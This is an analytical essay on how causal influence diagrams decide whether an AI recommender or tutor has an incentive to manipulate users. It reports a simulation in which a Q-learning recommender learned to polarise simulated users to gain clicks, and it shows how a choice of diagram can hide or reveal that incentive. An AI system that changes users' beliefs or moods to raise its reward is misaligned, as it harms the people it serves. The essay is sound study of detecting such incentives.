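# How the choice of causal diagram decides what counts as manipulation by an AI system

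## How a causal diagram yields a verdict of manipulation

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees next. Its developers usually train it to raise a measure of the person's response, such as clicks, and that response depends partly on what the person believes, wants and feels at the time. The system can raise this measure by finding content that suits the person, or by showing content that gradually turns the person into someone who clicks more. Many people would call such a change manipulation, even if nobody at the company planned it.

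Since 2019 a group of researchers, several of them at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, have tried to make the idea of manipulation exact enough to check. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose nodes represent an agent's decisions, its utilities and other variables of the environment, and whose arrows show causal influence. An agent here is any system that picks actions to do well on an objective. Applying the researchers' definitions to a diagram of a recommender and its user gives a verdict on whether the system has an incentive to change some part of the user's mind.

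The verdict can depend on how the analyst draws the diagram. Suppose two analysts study the same recommender and agree about which posts it shows and how often people click. One draws an arrow from the user's opinion to the clicks and concludes that the system has an incentive to change opinions. The other leaves the arrow out and concludes that it has no such incentive, even though the program and everything it does are the same in both cases.

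### Nodes, functions and interventions

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node stands for what the agent chooses, such as which post to show. A utility node stands for what the agent's training rewards, such as clicks. Structure nodes stand for everything else, such as the user's opinion, the user's mood or the news of the day. An arrow from one node to another means that changing the first from outside would change the second. Arrows into a decision node mark what the agent can observe before it chooses. A particular set of values for those observations is a decision context, written pa (for "parents").

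*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a recommender system as a running example. In its diagram, the user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the system uses to choose posts. The posts influence the user's later opinions, which affect the clicks.

The diagram contains no numbers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a graph, which gives only the structure of an interaction, from a model, which also gives the quantities. Its example is a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat and relies on a step counter because it cannot observe physical activity directly. The graph is the same whether the counter registers every step or misses half of them.

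The later papers supply the quantities with a structural causal influence model, which combines a causal influence diagram with functions and probabilities that specify how each variable depends on its parents. All the randomness in the model comes from background variables, one for each node, which represent whatever the modeller left out. The decision node is the only one without a function until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. Once the policy and the values of the background variables are set, the functions determine everything else. An optimal policy maximises expected utility.

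Given these functions, one can ask what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a particular value. This intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the function that normally determines X with the constant x. X then stops responding to its own causes, while everything downstream of X responds to the new value. Intervening differs from observing. Learning that a user is polarised is evidence about what the user has been reading, but making the user polarised by do(O=polarised) is not.

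The definition of an incentive requires nested interventions. O_d is the opinion the user would hold after seeing post d. U_{O_d} is then the click rate of a user who has that opinion but is looking at the post the system actually chose. This isolates the part of a post's effect on the click rate that occurs through the user's opinion.

### The incentive and the path test

The 2019 work tested each variable by whether the agent would gain if it could set that variable at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, pointed out that this test includes too many variables. A chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring that about. Predicting behaviour depends on whether the agent can change the variable through the decision actually available to it, and whether changing the variable affects utility.

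Everitt and his co-authors call the resulting notion an instrumental control incentive. There is one on a variable X, in decision context pa, if for all optimal policies

E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa].

The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects when it follows an optimal policy and X takes the value that results. On the left, the agent follows the same policy, but X takes the value it would have taken under some other decision d. If the two sides differ, part of the agent's expected utility depends on its influence on X. The 2021 definition leaves the choice of d implicit, but Carey and colleagues had already specified that it is enough for one alternative decision to make a difference in one context that can occur. The phrase "for all optimal policies" makes the condition harder to meet, because there is no incentive on X if even one optimal policy achieves its utility without relying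 on X.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain this more simply by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it through every other channel. There is an incentive on X if the choice made with the X-only copy affects utility. They note that a formal test of intention, which checks whether the agent would act differently if its decision had no effect on X, leads to the same condition on the graph.

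A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if and only if some directed path runs from the decision, through X, to a utility node. In the recommender diagram, the user's later opinions lie on such a path, but the user's original opinions do not, because nothing the system shows can change what the user thought beforehand.

The two halves of the proof support claims of very different strength. If no path runs from the decision through X to utility, then either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility. In both cases, replacing X with the value it would have had under another decision leaves utility unchanged. This holds whatever the functions are, so a missing path rules out the incentive. If there is a path, the proof shows only that an incentive is possible. It builds a toy model in which every variable on the path is 0 or 1 and copies the one before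 it, so that utility equals the decision. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X is then set to the value it would have had under decision 0, utility drops to 0. At least one set of functions therefore produces the incentive, but the proof does not show that the recommender being analyzed has similar functions.

A graph that "admits" an incentive shows only that the incentive is possible. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) applies the method to media recommenders and describes the graph as indicating either the possible presence of an instrumental goal or its categorical absence. The graph also cannot rank incentives by strength, as Everitt and colleagues concede. An opinion that accounts for nearly all of a system's clicks looks the same in the graph as one that accounts for a thousandth of them.

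### One recommender, three sets of numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the functions matter. The numbers fill in a small case that Everitt and colleagues use to explain their notation, in which a system shows a user either a political or an apolitical post. The example assumes that the user starts out moderate, that an apolitical post leaves the user moderate, and that a political post polarises the user. The click rate depends on both the post and the user's opinion. The "means" column is the main case, and each of the other two columns changes one entry in it.

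| Post | Opinion | Click rate: polarisation as means | Click rate: polarisation as by-product | Click rate: polarisation as cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apolitical | moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| apolitical | polarised | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| political | moderate | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| political | polarised | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the "means" column, an apolitical post leaves the user moderate and gets a click rate of 0.5. A political post polarises the user and gets 0.8, so the best policy is to show the political post. If the system showed the political post but the user's opinion stayed moderate, as it would have after an apolitical post, the click rate would fall to 0.3. Because 0.3 differs from 0.8, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. The political post is the better choice only because it changes that opinion; if the user stayed moderate, it would get a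 lower click rate than the apolitical post, 0.3 against 0.5.

In the "by-product" column, political posts are catchy, and a moderate user clicks on them as readily as a polarised one. The best policy is again to show the political post, which has a click rate of 0.8. Holding the user's opinion at moderate leaves that rate unchanged, so there is no incentive. The diagram has not changed, because opinion still affects clicks (a polarised user clicks less on apolitical posts), and an incentive is still possible according to the path test. The user also ends up just as polarised as in the previous case. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition ignores side effects, even those that every optimal policy produces, so the verdict offers little reassurance to anyone worried about the polarisation itself.

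In the "cost" column, the political post still beats the apolitical one, but polarisation lowers its success, since a user who stayed moderate would click at 0.9 rather than 0.8. Because these values differ, there is an incentive on opinion under the definition. The incentive is to keep the user moderate, but the system's actual policy polarises the user. The definition requires only that the values differ, regardless of which is higher. Evans and Kasirzadeh add a condition on direction: an agent has an instrumental goal to influence a variable in a certain way only if that particular influence raises its expected reward. By their standard, the system has a goal of polarising the user only in the "means" column.

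An engineer watching the deployed system could not tell the three columns apart. In each, the system shows the political post, the user becomes polarised, and the click rate is 0.8. Switching to apolitical posts would not help, because the click rate is then 0.5 in all three. The columns differ only in the entry for a political post shown to a user who stays moderate. The verdict depends on that entry, but the system's logs do not contain it because no policy produces that situation.

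This also explains why the two analysts disagree. In the example the opinion follows the post exactly, so the second analyst can drop the arrow from opinion to clicks and write the click rate as a function of the post alone: 0.5 for apolitical, 0.8 for political. The predictions for every policy stay the same, but there is no longer a path through opinion, and so no incentive. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues discuss two diagrams with this shape and note that weaker standards of causality in the older literature on influence diagrams would accept both. Under their stricter standard, only the diagram with the arrow is correct if opinion really does affect clicks.

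So on their account the two analysts disagree about a fact, namely what would happen to the clicks if someone changed the user's opinion and left the post alone, and one of them is wrong. That answer is reasonable as far as it goes, but to find out who is right, somebody has to change the opinion by a route other than the post and know when it has changed. Unlike turning on a sprinkler, setting an opinion is well defined only once the modeller has said which states of the user's mind belong to "opinion" and which belong to some other node.

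### A redesign and its hidden arrow

Omitted arrows have also caused trouble in the literature, in work on a proposed fix. Carey and colleagues suggested that designers stop rewarding the recommender for real clicks and instead reward it for the clicks that a model of the original user predicts. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward, which breaks the path and removes the incentive to cause them. The system still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks, so it should still deliver content the user likes. Unlike the analysts' disagreement over an arrow, this fix changes the system's objective, so the system's behaviour will probably change too.

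Whether this fix works depends on the data used to train the prediction model. If the model has learned from people who had already read many posts, its predictions include the effect of changed opinions. The 2020 paper proposed training the model on users who each saw a single post. It also warned that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can serve as a proxy for it, because an incentive on the proxy may lead to the same decisions.

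*Discovering Agents* (2022) re-examined the redesigned recommender using a more detailed graph, with extra nodes for the rules by which variables respond to their causes. Engineers commonly fit the user model to past data. If people had reacted differently to recommended content, the fitted model and its predictions would have been different. That dependence is a causal arrow, and the original diagram has no place to draw it. The paper concluded that the path test is reliable only where none of these rules, apart from the agent's own policy, depends on anything else in the graph. The earlier finding of "no incentive" therefore does not follow from the diagram if the recommender is built as engineers probably would build it. The finding could still be true, but one would have to show it by other means.

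### From an incentive to manipulation

None of the definitions so far mentions manipulation. The recommender example supplied the link. The computer scientist Stuart Russell worried that on social media, the "state of the world" that a learning system alters in pursuit of reward is the user's brain. In his words, "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". Carey and colleagues modelled this as a control incentive on the user's opinion. A year later, Everitt and colleagues asked how to maximise clicks without manipulating the user's opinions, and explained in a parenthesis that this meant having no instrumental control incentive on those opinions. This leads easily to a general test, under which a system is liable to manipulate a person if it has an incentive on a variable that stands for part of the person's mind. The test is appealing because a designer can apply it before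 training, to a whole class of training set-ups at once, without inspecting the finished system or deciding which opinions people ought to hold.

Whether the test captures what people mean by manipulation is a separate question. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) surveys earlier definitions and finds four ingredients in them: incentive, intention, covertness and harm. Incentive has roughly the sense used above, that the behaviour increases the reward the system gets in training. Intention requires more, that the behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about how it serves an objective. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The paper also reports a definition of harm, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it.

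Carroll and colleagues treat an incentive to influence people as neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A tutoring program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises has an incentive to change what its students believe, and it would be useless without one. A system may also fail to act on an incentive because it has had too little data or has learned a mediocre policy. Conversely, a language model may pick up manipulative phrases by imitating text from the internet, even though its objective gives it no incentive to influence readers. Carroll and colleagues still consider incentives important because they expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, and because designers can change incentives. They also regard covertness as a likely prerequisite for manipulation. On their view, influence that a person knows about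 is persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not.

Work from 2026 tends to define manipulation by covertness and process, and mostly omits incentives. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* distinguishes manipulation by whether it deliberately bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason. *The Hidden Puppet Master* lists features such as hidden intent, the exploitation of vulnerabilities and personal targeting, but does not require all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

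These definitions and the incentive test can give different verdicts on the same system. For example, the recommender in the "means" column could carry a notice, read and understood by every user, explaining that it shows political posts because they polarise people and polarised people click more. The influence would no longer be covert, so a definition based on covertness would probably stop applying, but the incentive would be unchanged. A verdict from a causal influence diagram is therefore best read as answering one part of the question, whether the system stands to gain by changing the person, and it is only as reliable as the diagram.

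Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is always a right diagram to find. They say that it is often ambiguous which nodes and arrows belong in a diagram, and that the discussion of incentives has tended to assume a single correct way of dividing the world into things, with clean boundaries between a person's preferences, their beliefs and the AI system. An experiment can in principle show whether an arrow between two given variables is missing, but it is much less clear what experiment would show that the variables were the right ones. The modeller has to decide how finely to divide the user's mind into variables, where belief ends and preference begins, and which variables to mark as ones the system must not use as a means.

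## A recommender whose user is drawn as one variable or as several

Two published diagrams of content recommendation represent the user differently. Everitt and colleagues use separate nodes for the user's opinions before the system shows anything, the user's opinions afterwards, and the user's clicks. Evans and Kasirzadeh, in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use one variable at each time step for everything about the user that the platform doesn't record.

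In the diagram with two opinion nodes, the path test flags the influenced opinions and the clicks, meaning that the graph admits an incentive on each. The flag on clicks is not a concern, since clicks are the objective. Everitt and colleagues suggest why the system might have an incentive to influence opinions. It may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so the system may gain by showing posts that stir strong emotions. Their diagram has no node for emotion, so the node labelled "opinions" must stand for more than opinions.

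Evans and Kasirzadeh start with how engineers set up a recommender that uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the system is in some state, recommends something, moves to a new state and collects a reward. The state is a record of recent behaviour, such as the number of clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day. A literal diagram of this setup contains recommendations, records and rewards, but no user.

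Evans and Kasirzadeh reject that diagram because of a thought experiment. Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Something outside the record must therefore affect what a user clicks next. The revised diagram has a variable for it, θ, at every time step, and an arrow from each recommendation to the next θ, because what people read can change what interests them.

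The new diagram has a path from a recommendation, through the user's next θ, to a later record and its reward. The test flags θ at each step, and also the records. Evans and Kasirzadeh sort these flags by hand. Designers want the system to influence the records, because a good record means that the user liked the recommendations, but they do not want it to influence θ. They call "user tampering" learnable if the system has an instrumental goal to affect θ at any step. In a footnote, Evans and Kasirzadeh write that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so their verdict concerns the user as a whole. It cannot distinguish a system that changes what Alice thinks about a tax from one that changes how much she enjoys reading about taxes.

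The theorem behind the path test covers a single decision, but this diagram has a decision at every step. Everitt and colleagues note that a single decision is enough to model the choice of a policy for the whole process. The flags make sense if we read the diagram that way, with the system choosing once how it will treat every user it meets.

### The polarisation simulation

Evans and Kasirzadeh also tested whether a learning system would act on such an incentive, using a small simulation from the early 2020s. A recommender offers a simulated user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The user's θ is three numbers, the chances that the user clicks on a post from each source. A "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the others, and a "moderate left" user at 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1. Two right-wing users mirror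 these, and a centrist starts at 0.4 for the centrist source and 0.2 for each of the others. The recommender sees only how many posts from each source it has shown and how many of them the user clicked. Its reward is 1 for each click.

One rule makes tampering possible. When the recommender shows a left-wing or right-wing user a post from the opposing side, the user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side is multiplied by a random factor that is greater than 1 on average, with the resulting chance capped at 0.75. The rule is loosely based on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

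A recommender might use this because it could bring more clicks. By rough arithmetic, 30 left-wing posts would bring about 12 clicks from the strong left user (30 × 0.4). Suppose eight right-wing posts were enough to push that user to the maximum. Those eight would bring only 0.8 clicks, but the remaining 22 left-wing posts would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

Evans and Kasirzadeh trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. They used the simple version, which keeps a table of estimates, rather than the neural-network version common in industry, because the simple one provably converges on the best policy. They ran the trained policy for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode learning what they liked, using mainly centrist and left-wing posts.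 In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although users clicked on few of them. In the second half it showed left-wing posts to these users, who were now further to the left. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whom the polarisation rule does not affect, got posts that suited a centrist. The pattern also appeared with four kinds of user who were not included in training.

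A cruder policy did about as well. It recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks per post. Some of its success may have come from polarising posts, but it showed those only by chance. The Q-learning system still learned the tampering strategy every time it was retrained, so the existence of a nearly equal alternative did not prevent tampering.

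The polarisation rule was deliberately built into the simulation, and only that rule changes the users' tastes. The experiment supports the claim that an ordinary learning method will find a route through the user if there is one. It does not show whether real users offer such a route, or how much a platform could gain by it.

In the simulation, a user's "opinion" consists only of the chances that they will click on each of three kinds of post. Recommendations never change the chance of clicking on a centrist post. A modeller who drew the three chances as separate nodes would find no path through the centrist one. With a single user node, the flag on θ is correct, because the system does benefit from changing the user, but it also covers a part of the user that the system cannot change.

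### Why the redesign needs a "before" and an "after"

The redesign that rewards the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the original user works only because the diagram has two opinion nodes. If a modeller merges them into one "opinions" node, then opinions feed the model, the model informs the choice of posts, and the posts change opinions, so the arrows form a cycle, which causal influence diagrams do not allow. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, 2025) explains that the usual rules for merging nodes also exclude groupings that create a cycle, and it develops a calculus without this restriction. One could break the cycle here by forbidding the system to consult the model when it chooses posts. But a path would then run from the posts through opinions and the model to the predicted clicks, so the redesigned system would get the same flag as the old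 one, even though its reward takes no account of changes in opinion.

Koen Holtman gives a numerical example of the redesign in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post *Counterfactual control incentives*. A system picks five posts to suggest one after another, and a user who declines a suggestion leaves the site. The user accepts a post about cats with probability 0.5. The user accepts a first post about pandas with probability only 0.4, but that post changes their opinion of pandas so much that they accept every later panda post. If all five suggestions need a click, cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average and panda posts get 2, so a system rewarded for real clicks shows pandas. A system rewarded for the clicks of the original user gives every panda post a click probability of 0.4, so it expects 0.66 clicks from pandas and shows cats.

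Holtman adds that if every available post changes people's minds about something, the user's mind will change however the redesigned system chooses.

It is easier to draw a variable for a user's opinions before the recommender influenced them than to identify when the user held those opinions. A platform rarely has enough data on one person to model that person's opinions at a given moment, so it pools the clicks of many users and sorts people into interest groups. Holtman points out that this makes it very difficult to separate original opinions from influenced ones. Carey and colleagues proposed training only on users who have each seen a single post, which would keep the two separate but discard most of the data.

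Evans and Kasirzadeh raise a different difficulty, which is that users also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. If someone takes up politics after an election, a system that still uses last year's model of them will serve them poorly. An engineer can refresh the model, but each refresh records as "original" whatever the recommender has done to the user since the last one. How often the platform refreshes the model therefore determines whether it protects the user's opinions from yesterday or from last year, but the diagram and the verdict of "no incentive" are the same either way.

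### Leaving the opinion out

The ordinary recommender is rewarded for real clicks. If we delete the influenced opinions from its diagram, their effect becomes part of the direct arrow from posts to clicks, and the path test has no opinion node left to flag.

A modeller who leaves out the opinion node entirely has made no mistake, unlike the analyst who drew the node but left out its arrow to the clicks. The arrow from posts to clicks means that changing the posts would change the clicks, which is true. Holtman makes the general point that one can always replace a node in the middle of a path with a plain arrow, or do the reverse, and get the same predictions. He treats the number of nodes on a path as a choice about the level of abstraction. This choice doesn't affect predictions of clicks, but it determines the result of a test that can flag only nodes.

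The literal diagram that Evans and Kasirzadeh started from is a published example of the omission, but their argument against it does not quite address manipulation. Their thought experiment about Alice and Bob shows that clicks depend on something missing from the records, which could be a fixed trait. A modeller could give each user an unchanging "interest in politics", which explains why Alice clicks and Bob doesn't, and draw no arrow into it from the recommendations. Under the path test, the system would then have no incentive to manipulate users. That incentive appears when the modeller adds an arrow from recommendations to θ. Evans and Kasirzadeh justify this arrow by the intuition that reading changes people, which is probably right, but the thought experiment gives no evidence of it.

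A recommender can have information about users' opinions even when its designer's diagram has no opinion node. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti found that recommenders build a geometrical representation of users' ideological positions from minimal data that any platform has, without anyone intending it. Showing that a recommender benefits from changing those positions would take a further step. But the finding suggests that a designer cannot justify omitting the node by saying that the platform never collected data on users' politics.

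Armstrong and Gorman show how an omitted node can undermine the redesign. Their system matches players in a mobile game to get them to buy expensive items. It can pair a new player with a stronger one who carries a flashy, overpriced sword, so that the newcomer loses, blames the lack of that sword and buys it. The redesign would reward the system for the purchases it predicts from the player's original ranking of the items. But the match also affects purchases in other ways, which the diagram represents with a single arrow. Armstrong and Gorman add a node for one of these, the player's knowledge of the game. The redesigned reward holds the ranking at its original value but lets this knowledge change.

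If knowledge and ranking vary independently, the redesign works. Suppose the flashy sword and a plain longsword are equally good, the player knows this at the outset, and a match against either sword teaches the player only that swords are useful. With the ranking held fixed, the model predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword whichever opponent the system picks, so the system gains nothing by picking the opponent with the flashy sword. Armstrong and Gorman argue that if knowledge and ranking are correlated, the system can learn to act just as it would if it were manipulating the ranking, because changes in knowledge carry information about changes in the ranking. Everitt replied that his group had added "instrumental" to the incentive's name to distinguish it from influence that is only a side effect.

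Holtman objects that the refined diagram has no direct arrow from the match to the purchases, which implies that knowledge and ranking are the only channels. An opponent who wins and steals everything the player owns would also raise sales, since the player has to replace the stolen goods. A designer could add a node for lost possessions, then others for embarrassment or boredom, and shield each from the reward. Holtman observes that every such step weakens the system's ability to raise purchases, and says that anyone who wants to shield every such variable could more simply choose the opponents at random. The list of user variables has no natural end, and a designer who wants a working product has to stop adding them at some point.

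### Merging two variables into one

A modeller who keeps every variable may still group them. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states the usual rule for grouped diagrams, which is that one group has an arrow to another if any member of the first has an arrow to any member of the second. The rule is sensible, but it can join unrelated arrows.

Suppose a news site can show either a calm or an alarming report about the local tap water. The alarming report convinces readers that the water is unsafe (belief B), and the calm one does not. Whether readers click depends only on the report and on their taste for drama (P), which no report can change. The diagram has an arrow from the decision to B and another from P to the clicks, but no path from the decision to the clicks runs through B or P. The test therefore rules out an incentive on either variable.

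If we merge B and P into one node, "the user's state of mind", that node keeps B's arrow from the decision and P's arrow to the clicks. A path now runs from the decision through the merged node to the clicks, so the graph admits an incentive on that node.

The full definition gives a different answer. Suppose the calm report has a click rate of 0.4 with everyone, while the alarming report has a click rate of 0.8 among readers with a strong taste for drama and 0.3 among the others. Each group is half the readership, and the site cannot tell them apart. The alarming report then averages 0.55, so the best policy is to show it. The test for an incentive on the merged node keeps the alarming report but gives readers the state of mind they would have had after the calm one. They now believe the water is safe, but their taste for drama is unchanged. The click rate is still 0.8 for half of them and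 0.3 for the other half, so the average stays at 0.55 and there is no incentive.

The two diagrams are consistent, because the coarse one only leaves an incentive possible, while the finer one shows that it does not exist. Readers can mistake "admits an incentive" for "has an incentive", and the literature makes this easy. Everitt and colleagues, for example, find the node for influenced opinions on a path and write that it "has an instrumental control incentive". In a diagram with a single node for the user, nearly any system will look like a possible manipulator if it affects people in one respect and its reward depends on them in another.

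Merging variables can also mislead a modeller who skips the graph and always computes the full definition, but in the opposite direction. Suppose that a user who is neither anxious nor distrustful of the site clicks on alarming posts at a rate of 0.6 and on calm ones at 0.5. Anxiety adds 0.2 to either rate, and distrust subtracts 0.2. An alarming post causes both and a calm post causes neither, so the rates stay at 0.6 and 0.5, and the best policy is to show the alarming post. Holding anxiety at the level it would have had after a calm post lowers the rate for the alarming post to 0.4, while holding only distrust at its calm-post level raises it to 0.8. The definition therefore finds an incentive on each variable, and the one on anxiety is worrying because the system gains clicks by making people anxious. But if the modeller has merged anxiety and distrust into one "mood" variable, holding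 mood at its calm-post level removes both effects. The rate is still 0.6, so the definition finds no incentive on the user's mood.

So drawing the user as a single node can cause a false alarm on the path test and false reassurance on the full calculation. Grouping their variables differently doesn't change how the news site or the anxious user behaves.

### Splitting a student into knowledge and dependence

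Sometimes the purpose of a system is to influence people, as Carroll and colleagues observed of tutoring programs. In an example from Carey and colleagues, a lecturer who cares about students' test results decides whether to put a lecture online. The path test flags attendance and test performance, but nobody would call the lecturer manipulative for wanting better results.

Suppose a tutoring program can give students either hints or unaided practice, and its reward is their score on a later test without help. Practice leads to a score of 0.8 and hints to 0.6. If the diagram has one node for the student, that node lies on the only path from the program's choice to its reward. If the program chooses practice but the student is held in the state that hints would have produced, the score falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The program therefore has an incentive to change the student under both the path test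 and the full definition. Under the general test, any incentive to change a person's mental state is a warning sign, so the program counts as liable to manipulate.

The student can also be drawn as two variables, knowledge and dependence on the program. Hints leave students knowing less and depending more on the program. If the test score depends only on knowledge, there is an incentive on knowledge but none on dependence, because a student with the same knowledge and more dependence would still score 0.8. A designer who was worried about dependence, and is content for a tutor to raise knowledge, can now conclude that the program isn't manipulative.

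The result depended on both separating the variables and the designer's judgement that knowledge was a proper thing to influence. The split alone still leaves part of the student's mind flagged. Evans and Kasirzadeh make the same kind of judgement when they call influence on the records desirable and influence on θ undesirable. Their judgement was easy to make because the records are not part of anyone's mind.

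The finding that the program does not manipulate students also depends on how it is rewarded. If the company rewards it for the number of exercises that students complete inside it, their dependence on the program probably raises the reward. Splitting the student into several variables then reveals an incentive to create dependence, which the one-node diagram did not separate from the incentive to teach. Here the finer diagram strengthens the case against the system, so splitting does not always favour the developer.

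Dependent students may do worse on an unaided exam than their knowledge would suggest, because they are used to having help. Suppose a student with full knowledge scores 0.7 if dependent and 0.8 if not. Because the scores differ, there is an incentive on dependence after all, but it is an incentive to keep dependence low, which any parent would want from a tutor. To get a result of no incentive from the test, a designer has to claim that dependence has no effect on exam scores, which is less plausible than claiming that it lowers them. The condition on direction that Evans and Kasirzadeh add would help here, since the program gains nothing by making students more dependent.

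Splitting the user into several variables also has a limit. Computing the verdict on dependence requires imagining a change in dependence while knowledge stays fixed. This is easy for some skills. But if a student has learned to solve problems only in the program's own notation, knowing the method and depending on the program may be the same thing, and then the split diagram requires an intervention that nobody could describe.

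### Removing everything else

The three operations so far all changed the node being tested. Changes elsewhere in the diagram disrupt the path test less. Suppose one modeller draws posts, opinions and clicks, while another also draws which headlines the user noticed, what the user said to friends about them and how tired the user was that evening. Both diagrams have the same opinion node. Will the path test treat that node the same way in each?

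It will, provided that the coarser diagram is a correct reduction of the finer one. The standard procedure is latent projection, which deletes chosen variables from a graph and adjusts the rest. It has two rules:

- Draw an arrow from A to B if the original graph had a directed path from A to B on which every variable in between is now gone.
- Draw a two-headed link between A and B if a deleted variable was a common cause of both.

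*Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (2014) shows both rules in one example. Vertex 7 affects vertex 2, which affects 5 and 6. When 2 is deleted, 7 gets arrows to 5 and 6, and a two-headed link joins 5 and 6 because 2 caused both. The paper also proves that the order of deletion does not matter, so two modellers who remove the same variables end up with the same graph.

If the full graph has a directed path from the decision through opinion to the clicks, deleting other variables along it leaves a directed path through opinion, because an arrow closes each gap. Conversely, each arrow in the reduced graph stands for a directed path in the full graph. If the reduced graph has a directed path from the decision through opinion to the clicks, joining the paths its arrows stand for gives such a path in the full graph. The full graph therefore flags opinion if and only if the reduced graph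 does.

The full definition also gives the same answer after variables are removed from a model, under suitable conditions. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) shows that such a removal preserves the results of interventions and counterfactuals among the remaining variables, and an incentive is a difference between two such results. According to the paper, the graph of the reduced model need not match the latent projection of the original graph in its general class of models, which may contain feedback loops. Without loops, removing a variable means substituting its function into the functions of the variables it affects, which then depend directly on its causes. An arrow in the projection may represent no actual dependence if two deleted routes cancel exactly, but the projection omits no route.

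A modeller who wants to preserve the calculated incentive should remove only variables that the system does not observe. Deleting the "model of original opinions" from the 2021 diagram, for example, makes projection draw an arrow from the original opinions straight to the choice of posts, as though the system could observe those opinions directly. This doesn't affect the path test, since its paths begin at the decision, but it may well change the best policy and therefore the calculated incentive.

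The two-headed links cause a separate problem. If the modeller deletes the original opinions, which affected both the system's model of the user and the user's later opinions, those two variables now share a hidden cause. Their background variables are correlated because both contain the deleted opinions. The structural causal influence models of Everitt and colleagues require independent background variables, so the reduced diagram, though correct as a projection, falls outside the class of models for which they stated their theorems.

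Correlations between the background variables don't affect the path test. Their proof that a missing path rules out an incentive works separately for each possible setting of those variables. Their proof that an existing path makes an incentive possible needs only one example, and the one they build is still available.

Other results in the same paper do depend on independence, including the test of whether a system would gain by observing a variable. If the modeller deletes the original opinions and forgets the two-headed link, the model of the user's opinions appears connected to the clicks only through the posts the system chooses. By that test, the system would have no use for information about the user, which is absurd for a personalised recommender. Engineers face the statistical side of this problem in their own data. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*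 (2025) describes how hidden common causes arise when the live system personalises on some feature and engineers train its successor on logs that omit that feature. In principle, hidden common causes should be impossible here, because a recommender's operators know everything that goes into a recommendation.

A modeller can repair the diagram by putting the common cause back as a node, as the 2021 diagram does by keeping the original opinions, or by using graphs that allow two-headed links, which *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) defines as marks for common causes that the graph may have left out. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) extends results on merged variables to these graphs, and shows that the standard rules for working out the effects of interventions, applied to the coarse graph, give valid results for the fine one. This result covers questions such as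 how many clicks a political post would get. It does not by itself show whether the recommender has an incentive, because that depends on a nested counterfactual: the click rate of a user who sees one post but has the opinions that another would have produced.

In practice, a modeller usually merges some variables and drops others. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives rules for doing both at once, which ordinary grouped diagrams don't allow because they must place every variable in a group. The rules preserve directed paths, and they add a link for a hidden common cause when the modeller drops a parent that two variables share. So if the coarse diagram has no cycles, a flag on opinion in the detailed diagram carries over to the group that contains opinion. A coarse diagram can add a flag, as it did for the news site, but it can lose one only if the modeller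 drops opinion altogether.

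## A recommender that can satisfy a taste or exploit a craving

Two recommenders trained for the same reward in the same environment have the same instrumental control incentives, even if one earns its reward by finding what people like and the other by getting them hooked. This is because these incentives depend on what every optimal policy relies on. Intention is a more promising way to tell the two systems apart, because it concerns the policy that a particular system follows. In the technical sense used here, intention requires only that we can describe the system as choosing a policy for its expected utility, and it implies nothing about consciousness.

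### Would the action still be worth it?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that, roughly, someone who performs an action intends an outcome if they would not have performed the action had it made no difference to that outcome. To test whether an agent intends to affect a variable, we hold the variable at the value the action would give it and let the agent choose a different action. If some alternative is now at least as good as the original action, the agent chose the original action for its effect on the variable.

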